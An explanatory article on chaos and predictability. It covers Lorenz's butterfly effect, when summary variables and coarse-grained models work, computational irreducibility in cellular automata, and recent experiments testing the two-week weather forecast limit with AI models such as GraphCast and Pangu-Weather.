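In the 1963 model, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as she likes if she makes the starting error small enough. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this may not be true of fluids with motions of many sizes, such as the atmosphere, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Better measurement then cannot extend the forecast past a finite limit. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, although many people use the term for any kind of chaos. The name comes from the title of a 1972 talk by Lorenz, a question about whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz had earlier used a sea gull as his image, and according to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), the session's organiser, Philip Merilees, chose the title while Lorenz was out of the country.

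Storm systems about 1,000 km across contain clouds, and clouds contain small eddies. In Palmer's account of the talk, Lorenz said that errors in forecasting the position and strength of storm systems double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. An error in the eddies therefore soon leads to an error in the clouds, and then in the storm.

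Palmer illustrates the argument with a weather model that divides the air into boxes. Suppose the model can forecast storms seven days ahead, and its only fault is that it ignores everything smaller than a box. Halving the size of the boxes limits the errors to smaller motions. If each halving leaves errors that grow twice as fast, the first extends the forecast by half of seven days, the second by a quarter, and so on.

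| Times the boxes have been halved | Days added by the last halving | Forecast horizon in days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | | 7 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 13.125 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 13.993 |
| Without end | | 14 |

If every halving added the full seven days, the horizon would have no limit. But if each step adds a fixed fraction q of what the previous step added, the total approaches the first term divided by 1 − q. Palmer uses q = 1/2, so the limit is 7/0.5 = 14 days.

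The standard theory of turbulence, which Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1941, gives a slightly larger fraction. An eddy's turnover time is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so halving the size multiplies the time by about 0.63. The total is then about 2.7 times the turnover time of the largest eddies, however small the first error was. Lorenz's 1969 calculation put the limit of forecasts at about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest weather patterns. The argument depends on small eddies having enough energy to turn over faster than large ones. If they turned over no faster, the fraction would be 1 and the sum would grow without limit.

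An endless sum also requires endlessly small eddies, but in real air viscosity (internal friction) smooths out motion below roughly a millimetre. Errors smaller than that grow at a single exponential rate, so the ordinary horizon formula applies again and greater precision would, in principle, extend the forecast.

*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the precision needed to forecast past Lorenz's limit. In a wind of 10 metres per second, eddies a kilometre across turn over in about 100 seconds. By the formula, extending the forecast by another 100 seconds would mean dividing the starting error by a number with more than 10,000 digits. The random motion of air molecules would make extra precision useless long before measurements became that exact. Lorenz's limit is therefore not strictly absolute for real air, but no forecaster could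 get past it by measuring more precisely.

Valadão and colleagues also simulated error growth in a shell model, a simplified picture of turbulence with one variable for each size of eddy. Larger errors grew more slowly than smaller ones, as the theory predicts, except among the very smallest errors. Viscosity did not affect the growth rate. Two runs that began in the same state still diverged when each had its own random molecular noise, although the noise did not change the average strength of the larger eddies. They also tried a disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies, the nearest thing in the model to a real butterfly. It shrank, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, before it began to grow. They conclude that a butterfly could change the weather in theory, but that its effect may first fade until nobody could distinguish it from molecular noise. A shell model does not represent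 locations, so it cannot show what happens to a disturbance at a particular place.

When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody knew whether the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow have a finite horizon of this kind. He linked the question to a then-unsolved Millennium Prize Problem about those equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) has since presented a proof, found by one of the company's AI systems, that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. That solves the prize problem, but the breakdown of some flows does not by itself show that tiny errors in ordinary weather must reach the largest scales within a fixed time.

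Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that errors in these large patterns, rather than in the smallest motions, may often limit today's forecasts of weather between about 10 and 1,000 km across. In those cases, better measurements of the large patterns can still improve the forecast.

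### What stays predictable in a chaotic system

Chaotic systems differ widely in how far ahead they can be predicted. The time 1/λ, in which a small error grows about 2.7-fold, is about a millisecond for chaotic electrical circuits, according to Wikipedia's *Chaos theory*, and about 5 million years for the solar system, according to an online physics dictionary's entry *Lyapunov exponent*. At the solar system's rate, chaos enlarges an error by only a tenth of a percent in 5,000 years, so it hardly affects the forecast of an eclipse. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would take about 115 million years to grow to the distance from the Earth to the sun.

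Long-run averages can also be stable when individual paths are not. Two runs of Lorenz's 1963 model that start almost together soon visit the two wings at different times, and nobody can predict which wing either will be on much later. Yet over a long enough period, each run spends half its time on each wing, because the equations stay the same if x and y both change sign. Some chaotic systems lack such dependable averages. Emanuel writes that Lorenz was particularly interested in systems that behave one way for a while and then switch unpredictably to another, and that scientists still do not know whether the Earth's climate is one of them.

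A chaotic system is deterministic and can be simple, although people often use "chaotic" to mean random or complicated. Lorenz's model is chaotic with only three variables, while a mechanical clock has many parts but runs predictably.

Chaos requires more than exponential growth of errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of a rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step, as a savings account with 10 percent interest does. If a bank gets the opening balance wrong by one percent, the error in dollars grows exponentially, but so does the balance, and the forecast is still wrong by one percent decades later. In a typical chaotic system, the state stays within bounds. The dynamics stretch nearby states apart and fold them back into the same region, much as a baker kneads dough, so an error can grow until it is as large as the whole range of possible states.

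### How to tell whether a real system is chaotic

Lorenz (1982) considered the atmosphere's failure to repeat itself sufficient evidence that it is unstable, meaning that small differences between its states grow. A deterministic system that stays within bounds will eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences did not grow, it would then repeat its past almost exactly. The argument assumes that the atmosphere is deterministic, since a system driven by chance would not repeat itself either. It also doesn't show how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory shows that predictability will eventually decay, but "nothing about the rate of decay".

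An experimenter can get much stronger evidence by starting the system many times from nearly the same state and measuring how the runs separate. In a chaotic system, the gaps should grow exponentially until they are about as large as the system allows, and each tenfold reduction in the starting gap should delay the separation by the same amount of time. If random noise is driving the runs apart, reducing the starting gap stops delaying the separation once the gap is smaller than the noise. Identifying what causes the stretching and folding also strengthens the evidence. Emanuel reports that researchers have shown some catalytic chemical reactions to be chaotic.

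Astronomers cannot restart the solar system, so they calculate its Lyapunov exponent from equations that have passed very precise tests. Few other sciences have equations that good. Lorenz warned in 1969 that "we do not know the governing equations for any real systems" (quoted in *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics*, 2021).

A single noisy record is much weaker evidence of chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that researchers can fit an exponential curve to any growth in uncertainty, and warns against inferring chaos from simple tests that find some exponential growth in noisy data. Records of a patient's tumour or a person's moods are usually short and noisy, and nobody can return the patient or person to the same starting state to repeat the observation. If such a record is hard to predict, the cause could be chaos, chance or something nobody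 measured, and the record alone may not show which.

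## Which systems can be modelled without simulating their parts

A mechanic can forecast a tyre's pressure on a hot day to within a few percent without knowing anything about the individual air molecules in it. The molecules' paths are chaotic, and according to *Prediction* (2010), nobody can predict a molecule's path beyond a few collisions. The mechanic uses an abstract model, which predicts a few summary variables without simulating the parts. Building such a model requires coarse-graining, which means replacing detailed variables with averages or summaries and dropping the rest.

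### A test for summary variables

An abstract model works if the future of its summary variables depends, to within a small error, on those variables alone. Researchers call the summary closed if a forecaster who knows the whole past of every part cannot predict it noticeably better than one who knows only the summary's past.

Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, states the test exactly. Let X be the detailed state and Z the summary, and let I(A; B) be the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The summary is closed if

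I(past of X; future of Z) − I(past of Z; future of Z) = 0.

Software can be modelled without simulating the hardware it runs on. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that adds a and b to get c. The value of c depends on a and b, and the behaviour of individual electrons in the transistors makes no difference to it.

A useless summary can also pass this test. If it gives every possible state the same value, nobody can forecast it better than anyone else. A useful summary must also be short and include whatever the forecaster wants to know. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) therefore starts with the quantity to be predicted and treats two detailed states as the same if they lead to the same predictions for it.

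### Why a gas passes

Rosas applies the test to a simple model of a gas, the Ehrenfest model. It has N particles in two connected chambers, and at each step at most one particle, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber. Suppose that 80 of 100 particles are in the left chamber. The next particle to move has an 80 percent chance of coming from the left, whichever 80 particles are there. A complete list of positions would therefore give no better prediction of the future number on the left than the current number does.

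Tracking how many particles are in a given state takes far less computing than tracking the state of each one. With 50 particles that can each be in one of two states, there are 2^50 possible arrangements but only 51 possible counts. Rosas calculates that after a single set of noisy measurements, a supercomputer would need about forty thousand years to update the probabilities of all the arrangements, but only a few millionths of a billionth of a second to update those of the counts.

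The test works here because the model's rules treat all the particles alike. If half of them moved faster than the others, the total count would no longer be enough, because a chamber of fast particles would empty sooner than one with the same number of slow particles. Counting the fast and slow particles separately would fix this.

The model also shows why large numbers make a gas so steady. After a long time, each particle is equally likely to be in either chamber, independently of the others. A single particle adds either 0 or 1 to the count on the left, with a variance of 1/4. The variances of independent particles add up, so the count has a variance of N/4 and a standard deviation of √N/2. Dividing this by the expected count, N/2, gives the typical fluctuation as a share of the count:

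(√N/2) / (N/2) = 1/√N.

| Particles | Expected number on the left | Typical fluctuation | Fluctuation as a share of the expected number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.1% |
| 10^25 (roughly a cubic metre of air) | 5 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^-11 % |

The pressure of a gas is steady because it comes from an immense number of molecules hitting the walls of its container. Temperature measures the average energy of their motion. In an ideal gas, the pressure p, volume V and temperature T obey pV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is measured from absolute zero. If someone warms a sealed, rigid canister from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure rises by 10 percent, whatever the individual molecules are doing.

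Laplace's demon could predict a deterministic gas slightly better than we can from the summary, because it would know every molecule's path and could forecast the tiny fluctuations. The summary's current values therefore determine its future values only approximately. But the demon's advantage would be far too small for any pressure gauge to detect.

### What makes a summary sufficient

Averaging works well only when the parts are weakly linked. Suppose that each of N parts fluctuates by one unit and that every pair has a correlation of ρ. Their average then fluctuates by

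√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

For a million independent parts, this is 0.001. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.01, it is about 0.1, and adding more parts will hardly reduce it.

It also helps if the summary consists of quantities that are conserved or change slowly. Collisions between gas molecules transfer energy but leave the total unchanged. The simplest climate models track the Earth's total energy, treating the planet as one body that absorbs sunlight and gives off heat.

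A cup of coffee loses energy to the room, but slowly. If it starts at 80°C in a room at 20°C and the difference halves every ten minutes, it will be at 50°C after ten minutes and 35°C after twenty. Its temperature T obeys

dT/dt = −k(T − 20),

where k is a constant. The rate of change depends only on the present temperature, so it does not matter how the coffee reached it. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) suggests that variables with equations of this kind are good choices for a large-scale description.

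The equation works because the molecules share out their energy in a tiny fraction of a second, while the coffee takes minutes to cool. Pouring in cold milk leaves the cup hot on one side and cold on the other. One temperature cannot describe that cup, so the model fails for a few seconds, until stirring evens out the heat.

### Why most parameters hardly matter

An abstract model can also succeed because its predictions depend on only a few combinations of the system's parameters. For example, a particle hopping along a line might follow one of two rules. Under the first, it moves one site left or right at each step with equal probability. Under the second, it stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two sites, left or right with equal probability. After one step the results are very different, because the first rule always moves the particle and the second usually doesn't.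 After 10,000 steps, both rules give the same bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 100 sites, because the average squared jump is 1 in each case. Physicists call it universality when systems that differ in detail behave alike on large scales.

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) measured this effect in a model of hopping particles with seven parameters, one for each possible move. It calculated how much a small change in each combination of parameters would alter the observed distribution of particles. After one step, all the combinations mattered equally. With more steps, a few came to matter far more than the rest, chiefly those that set the number of particles, their average drift and how fast they spread.

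They found much the same in the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Their version had 13 parameters, and they ran it at the critical temperature, where the material is about to become magnetic. As they looked at fewer and fewer points on the grid, only two combinations of parameters still mattered. One measures the distance from the critical temperature, and the other measures the strength of an outside magnetic field.

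Machta and colleagues call models with this property "sloppy", and report the same pattern in models from other sciences, including one of signalling inside cells. Measuring the least important parameter combinations in their comparison would take around ten billion times as much data as measuring the most important one. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Transtrum and colleagues, 2021) reviews further examples from biology, economics and engineering. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) suggests that sloppiness is why people can understand a complex world at all.

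That may be right, but sloppiness is a property of models. If a sloppy model's equations are right, a forecaster can get many of its parameters wrong and still predict well, but sloppiness does not show that the equations are right. It also depends on what researchers observe. Machta and colleagues note that it should not appear in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time.

### Wentworth's argument that chaos creates abstractions

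John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argues that chaos helps make abstract models possible. On a frictionless billiard table, small errors soon leave a forecaster with no idea where the balls are. But the collisions conserve energy, so a 1 percent error in the forecaster's initial estimate of the total energy will still be 1 percent much later. The number of balls and the size of the table do not change either. For a gas, the corresponding quantities are energy, number of molecules and volume, which are enough to calculate the temperature and pressure.

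A deterministic and reversible system cannot lose information, but a forecaster's early knowledge of it can still become useless for predicting its coarse details. According to Wentworth, that knowledge becomes knowledge about how the coarse details of the later state relate to very fine ones, which nobody can measure.

Wentworth extends the argument from the distant future to anything "far away". When two people talk, the air between them scrambles the motions of individual molecules, but the sound waves still reach the listener. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes a result he calls the telephone theorem. If influences spread only from neighbour to neighbour, the only information that still matters far away is information that each stage passes on almost perfectly. He conjectures that many different kinds of minds will therefore arrive at roughly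 the same concepts, and that these are mostly the ones people already use.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shares Wentworth's aim but found a serious gap in the mathematics. The telephone theorem describes an infinite limit, and Soares could not derive a useful statement about finite systems from it. He also found an example in which the infinite result differs from what finite systems approach as they grow. Any real collection of trees or windows is finite, so the theorem does not yet explain why people have those concepts. Wentworth has since said that he underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite systems.

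In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results, including the telephone theorem, and criticised the progress of his research. In reply, Wentworth conceded that he had claimed too much by assuming that whatever survives perfectly would also be short enough to make a simple summary. A hard disk, for example, can preserve trillions of bits for years, and genes persist through generations of copying. Wentworth treats the shortness of most useful summaries as something people have observed about the world.

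Chaos does not fully explain the gas's behaviour, either. *What is nonequilibrium?* points out that mixing, the thorough scrambling of a system's states, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the system to settle into equilibrium. Two balls on a billiard table can be as chaotic as a gas, but they hit the cushions irregularly. Such impacts average out to a steady pressure only when there are a vast number of molecules.

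Other critics object that the right summary depends on what someone wants to know. Temperature and pressure don't help someone predict when the smell of perfume will reach the other side of a room. Wentworth replies that for any observer, human or alien, the energy, volume and number of molecules contain all the information usable for predicting a gas's motion after a short time. He has a point, because a short summary doesn't exist just because someone wants one. But observers choose which quantities to predict and how far ahead, and they may want to predict where the perfume will be before it has spread evenly.

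Some human concepts do not seem to fit the argument. An ancient chronicle's accuracy may have left no trace detectable today, yet historians still understand what "accurate" means. Wentworth accepts that chaos in physical systems does not account for every human concept. He expects a broader version of his theory to cover such cases by including people's models of the world and of each other, but he has not shown that it does. *Natural Latents* (2025), a later and more formal version of the theory, gives conditions under which one observer's concepts will translate into another's, but does not prove that most everyday concepts meet them.

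### Computational irreducibility

Moore's particle, which bounces between mirrors, is computationally irreducible because, in general, a forecaster can predict its path only by following it step by step. Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the term, argues in the essay *Can AI Solve Science?* that there is no shortcut to predicting many systems.

Wolfram reasons that a natural system and anyone trying to predict it are both carrying out computations, and that these are equally sophisticated. The forecaster therefore cannot expect, in general, to work out what the system will do faster than the system does it. Both this argument and his view of how common such systems are are hypotheses. He writes on Wolfram Science that he strongly suspects this irreducibility in the vast majority of natural behaviour that looks complex.

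Wolfram's favourite examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells that all change at once, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a next colour to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour. The network usually predicted the simple parts correctly, but was only vaguely right about the complicated ones.

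Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether simpler rules could predict a coarse version of these patterns. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and gave each block a single colour. They counted a coarse-graining as successful only if running the original rule and then summarising the result always gave exactly the same pattern as summarising first and then running the simpler rule. They found a successful coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules.

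Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld put the cells into groups of three and coloured a group black only if all three cells were black. These groups follow rule 128, under which a group stays black only if both neighbouring groups are also black. For example, if 15 black cells fill five groups and all the cells around them are white, the solid block loses one cell at each end at every step of rule 146. After three steps, nine cells remain, which fill three groups. Rule 128 goes from five black groups to three in one step. Changing a single cell without changing its group's colour can alter the detailed pattern over an ever larger area, but the pattern of groups stays exactly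 the same.

Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, however. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote, the only elementary rule with such a proof was rule 110, which can run any computer program. *Prediction* overstates their result when it describes rule 110 as relatively simple and predictable after coarse-graining. The simple version is rule 0, which turns every cell white. To obtain it, Israeli and Goldenfeld coloured a block of five cells black only if it had the pattern white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so every block is white after the first step. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, explain that every reduction to rule 0 relies on a pattern that the original rule never produces. Their faster search found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had been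 unable to coarse-grain.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an irreducible automaton with a more informative summary. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, and a forecaster can easily predict the digits while ignoring the letters. This proves that a system with irreducible details can have a predictable summary, but the example is artificial because the letters never affect the digits.

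*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) treats irreducibility as a failure to identify the right variables. Evidence from cellular automata does not support this, since finding a predictable summary of an automaton does not provide a shortcut to its details. Wolfram says that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that someone can predict with limited effort, but a forecaster needs a pocket that contains what she wants to predict.

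### When abstract models fail

Turbulent air has eddies of many sizes, each turning over only somewhat faster than the next size up, so no size clearly separates fast motions from slow ones. AI weather models predict coarse-grained variables, so they too leave out eddies that will eventually affect the ones they include. Some systems without such a separation can still be modelled abstractly. At the critical temperature, the Ising model has fluctuations of all sizes, and a few parameters still determine their statistics, though not where each fluctuation will appear.

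A summary can also fail to predict what a system will do if the system amplifies a single small event. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C. Two bottles of it may have the same temperature and pressure, but these are averages over many molecules and don't show whether a bottle contains a speck of ice. If one does, it will start to freeze while the other stays liquid.

Some systems can settle into any of several long-run patterns of motion. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld discuss a chaotic system with two. A summary can record which pattern the system is in and ignore its exact path. But if the system starts near the boundary between the two, a tiny difference in its starting state may determine which one it enters, and we cannot predict that from the summary.

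Forecasts for even very large populations can be wrong if the underlying rates change. Suppose an insurer has a million customers and expects 1 percent of them to die in a year. If the deaths are independent, the total should be within a few hundred of 10,000. If a new disease raises the death rate to 1.1 percent, the insurer should expect 11,000 deaths, about ten standard deviations above the forecast. Adding customers would make the forecast look more precise but would not reduce this error.

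Parts that learn or adapt can change the rules they follow. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe rule 184 as a simple model of traffic, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty and otherwise waits. Averaging over pairs of spaces gives a good abstract model with three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Real drivers, unlike these cars, may read about a jam and all take the same side road. Tumours also adapt, as treatment kills the vulnerable cells and leaves resistant ones to multiply. A modeller can sometimes repair the abstract model by adding a variable, such as the share of drivers who use a traffic app. But if every driver learns something different, she may need so many variables that she is in effect simulating each driver.

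## Simulation experiments on how far ahead weather can be forecast

Meteorologists use computer models to study how quickly two nearly identical states of the atmosphere drift apart, because they cannot restart the atmosphere itself. These simulations are the main evidence for the common claim that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. In 2026 two researchers got an AI weather model to follow the real weather for almost four weeks. This may not contradict the claim, because they had to know in advance what the weather would be, and other experiments suggest that very small errors grow too slowly in AI models.

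### How a twin experiment works

In a twin experiment, researchers run the same weather model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how long the runs take to diverge. One run represents the real weather, and the other is a forecast that began with a slight measurement error. Because both use the same equations, the forecast has no model error, and any difference between the runs comes from their starting states.

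In an ordinary chaotic model, each tenfold cut in the starting difference between two simulations delays their separation by the same amount of time. In a model with the butterfly effect, each further cut adds less time than the one before, so the forecast horizon levels off. Researchers can therefore test for the butterfly effect by repeating the experiment with smaller and smaller starting differences.

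A twin experiment measures how predictable the model is. Its result applies to the atmosphere only if errors grow the same way in both. Nobody can check this directly for very small errors, because real forecasts always start with much larger ones.

### Where the two-week limit comes from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, although many people credit it to Lorenz's 1969 argument about errors that spread from small scales to large ones. Charney's group found that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days, which means they grew about sevenfold in two weeks. Extrapolating from this result gave a limit of about two weeks. Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the processes that drive storms outside the tropics,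 so it is more useful for illustrating the limit than for measuring it.

Newer models include these processes and give slightly longer limits. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that cutting the starting error of current forecasts to a tenth would keep them skillful for up to about 15 days in the mid-latitudes. Falko Judt and Tobias Selz ran twin experiments with models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds directly. Errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

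In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested for a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast. They used ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They took the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere on one day in June 2021, reduced it in stages to a thousandth of its original size, and ran five slightly different forecasts at each stage. They counted a forecast as useless once the differences in wind between the forecasts had reached about half their eventual size.

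At first, each reduction in the starting error extended the forecast horizon by the same amount. Once the error was below about a tenth of its present size, reductions added less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. A more detailed version of ICON, which needed too much computing power to run for more than three days, showed why. The tiny starting differences in the winds grew about 300-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain. They then spread outwards through waves and the air flowing out of the cloud tops. After two days the growth had slowed to about one doubling a day.

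The estimates range from 12 days to more than 20 partly because researchers measure different things. A forecast can be too poor for one purpose on day 12 and still be slightly better than a random guess on day 17. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts also removes some of the random error, and Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that this extends forecast skill to about 23 days. A limit appears in all the physics-based models, but its exact length differs between them.

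### How far ahead forecasts have skill in 2026

Meteorologists often score a forecast by how well it predicts departures from normal for the time of year. Suppose that four places will be 2 degrees above normal, 2 below, 1 above and 1 below. A forecast gets the first two exactly right but has the signs of the last two the wrong way round, so it predicts +2, −2, −1 and +1. To score it, we multiply the forecast and actual departures at each place, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

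(4 + 4 − 1 − 1) / √(10 × 10) = 0.6.

This score, the anomaly correlation, is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for one unrelated to the real pattern. By convention, forecasters treat 0.6 as the lowest useful score. They usually apply the score to the pattern of high and low pressure about five kilometres up, which is easier to predict than rain in a particular town.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts from Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI weather model, stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days. Like most AI weather models, Pangu-Weather is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and outputs the state some hours later. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds each output back in. These models typically train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based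 model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5 and also runs one of the world's leading physics-based forecasts.

AI models now forecast at least as well as physics-based ones on many measures. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) report that AI models rival physics-based ones up to about two weeks ahead, and up to about a month when forecasts are scored as probabilities. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) also say, in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, that AI models excel up to 15 days ahead. Some are already used operationally, including the global model that *AICON* (2026) describes. According to heise online's *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models*, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 is at least as accurate as physics-based models.

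AI models still depend on physics-based models for most of their training data and starting states. They also do worse when the weather goes beyond anything in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record-breaking events better than AI models did (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2026).

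Forecasters call the period from two weeks to two months ahead the "predictability desert". Forecasts for this period still have some skill, mainly for slow changes in the tropics and the oceans and for averages over long periods or large areas. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather. The model performed about as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and better on several measures in weeks five and six.

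*Long-Range Distillation* (2025) also matched ECMWF's long-range system. It used one AI model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather, then trained another on it to forecast weeks ahead in a single step. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) used AI to correct physics-based forecasts of a large weather pattern that moves slowly across the tropics, which kept the forecasts skillful for two to eight days longer. These results do not break the two-week limit, which applies to individual weather systems. Forecasting that next month will be wetter than usual does not require predicting which days it will rain.

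### Choosing the start after seeing the weather

Vonich and Hakim asked whether a better starting state would let an AI model forecast individual weather systems much further ahead. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and outputs the state six hours later. They chose two start times a day throughout 2020, for a total of 732 cases.

For each case, they ran a forecast from the ordinary ERA5 start and compared it with what had actually happened. They then calculated how a small change to each number in the start would affect the total error L, and moved all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduced it. In its simplest form, each step is

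new start = old start − η × (∂L/∂start),

where η controls the size of the step. They repeated this many times for a two-day forecast, then lengthened the forecast by three days at a time until it covered 14 days.

The adjusted starts reduced the squared error at ten days by 86 percent on average, equivalent to a cut of about 63 percent in the typical error. The squared error fell by at least 77 percent in every case. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the method to 32 days. These simulations stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days, and after 15 days they were about as accurate as ordinary ones after five.

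These simulations are hindcasts, which cover dates in the past. Meteorologists often test models with hindcasts, but they normally keep the later weather out of the calculation. Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to choose the starting state, which a forecaster on 1 March cannot do because she doesn't yet know the weather of 28 March. As Vonich and Hakim say, the experiment shows that such starting states exist, but whether anyone could find them in time to make a forecast is an open question.

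Some of the adjustment may have corrected real mistakes in ERA5. On average, it strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But when Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to the starting conditions of every forecast, the error fell by only 1 to 2 percent. Almost all the improvement came from changes specific to each date, which they could find only because they knew what happened next.

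A wrong starting state can cancel out a fault in the weather model, so a better forecast does not prove that the new starting state was closer to the truth. Similarly, a clock that gains five minutes a day will show the right time tomorrow morning if its owner sets it five minutes slow this morning.

Vonich and Hakim checked for this by running Pangu-Weather from the adjusted starting conditions. If these were simply more accurate, they should improve any good model's forecasts. At four days, they reduced GraphCast's squared error by 62 percent. Pangu-Weather's error fell by only 21 percent, its largest reduction at any lead time, and some of its forecasts got worse.

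The comparison puts Pangu-Weather at a slight disadvantage, because the model uses only one of the two adjusted states and has a finer grid, so Vonich and Hakim had to interpolate the data. Still, much of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast. In their earlier study of a single heatwave, the adjusted states had helped both models about equally, and they had concluded that model error was not very important, but the larger sample did not support that conclusion.

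### Was the start wrong, or the model?

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim tried to separate forecast error caused by the starting state from error caused by the model. They used forecasts of up to ten days from 36 start dates in 2017. This time, as well as the starting state, they could adjust GraphCast itself by adding small corrections to the numbers the network had learned in training.

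Adjusting only the starting conditions reduced the squared error over the ten days by 79 percent, adjusting only the model reduced it by 76 percent, and adjusting both reduced it by 80 percent. Because adjusting either one can compensate for errors in both, the size of the improvement does not show whether the original error was in the starting conditions or the model.

In one test, Vonich and Hakim reduced GraphCast's error at ten days by 71 percent by changing the model with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, equal to about 0.004 percent of those in the model. They fitted these numbers separately for each date, using the known outcome. The earlier result may also partly reflect fitting to a known outcome, because a starting state contains nearly 11 million adjustable numbers.

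They then tested each change to the starting conditions on Pangu-Weather as well, and the computer kept the change only if it improved both models' forecasts. If a change helped only GraphCast, the computer rejected it and adjusted GraphCast instead. The table shows how much the typical error in the pressure pattern fell, averaged over days one to ten.

| What Vonich and Hakim adjusted | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
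| --- | --- | --- |
| Start only, no referee | 79% | 14% |
| Start, with referee | 31% | 21% |
| Start and model, with referee | 75% | Not applicable |

With the referee, the same starts helped the two models by more similar amounts. This suggests that many of the original changes to the start compensated for faults in GraphCast, though the figures do not show exactly how many. When Vonich and Hakim used the corrections to GraphCast without the matching start, its forecasts were worse by day five, so the two sets of changes only worked together. The models may also share faults that the referee does not reveal, since both were trained on ERA5.

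Vonich and Hakim first took their 30-day result as evidence that the atmosphere is more predictable than people thought. In the follow-up, they write that the new results raise "uncertainty about our earlier interpretation", because they cannot tell where a meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. Overfitting means adjusting a model so closely to one set of data that the changes are useless for other data.

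### AI models lack the butterfly effect

Selz and Craig gave six AI models the same tiny starting differences that they had given ICON. The AI models fell into two groups. In the first, which included Pangu-Weather, small differences grew no faster than large ones. Each reduction in the starting error added the same amount of time to the forecast, with no sign of a limit.

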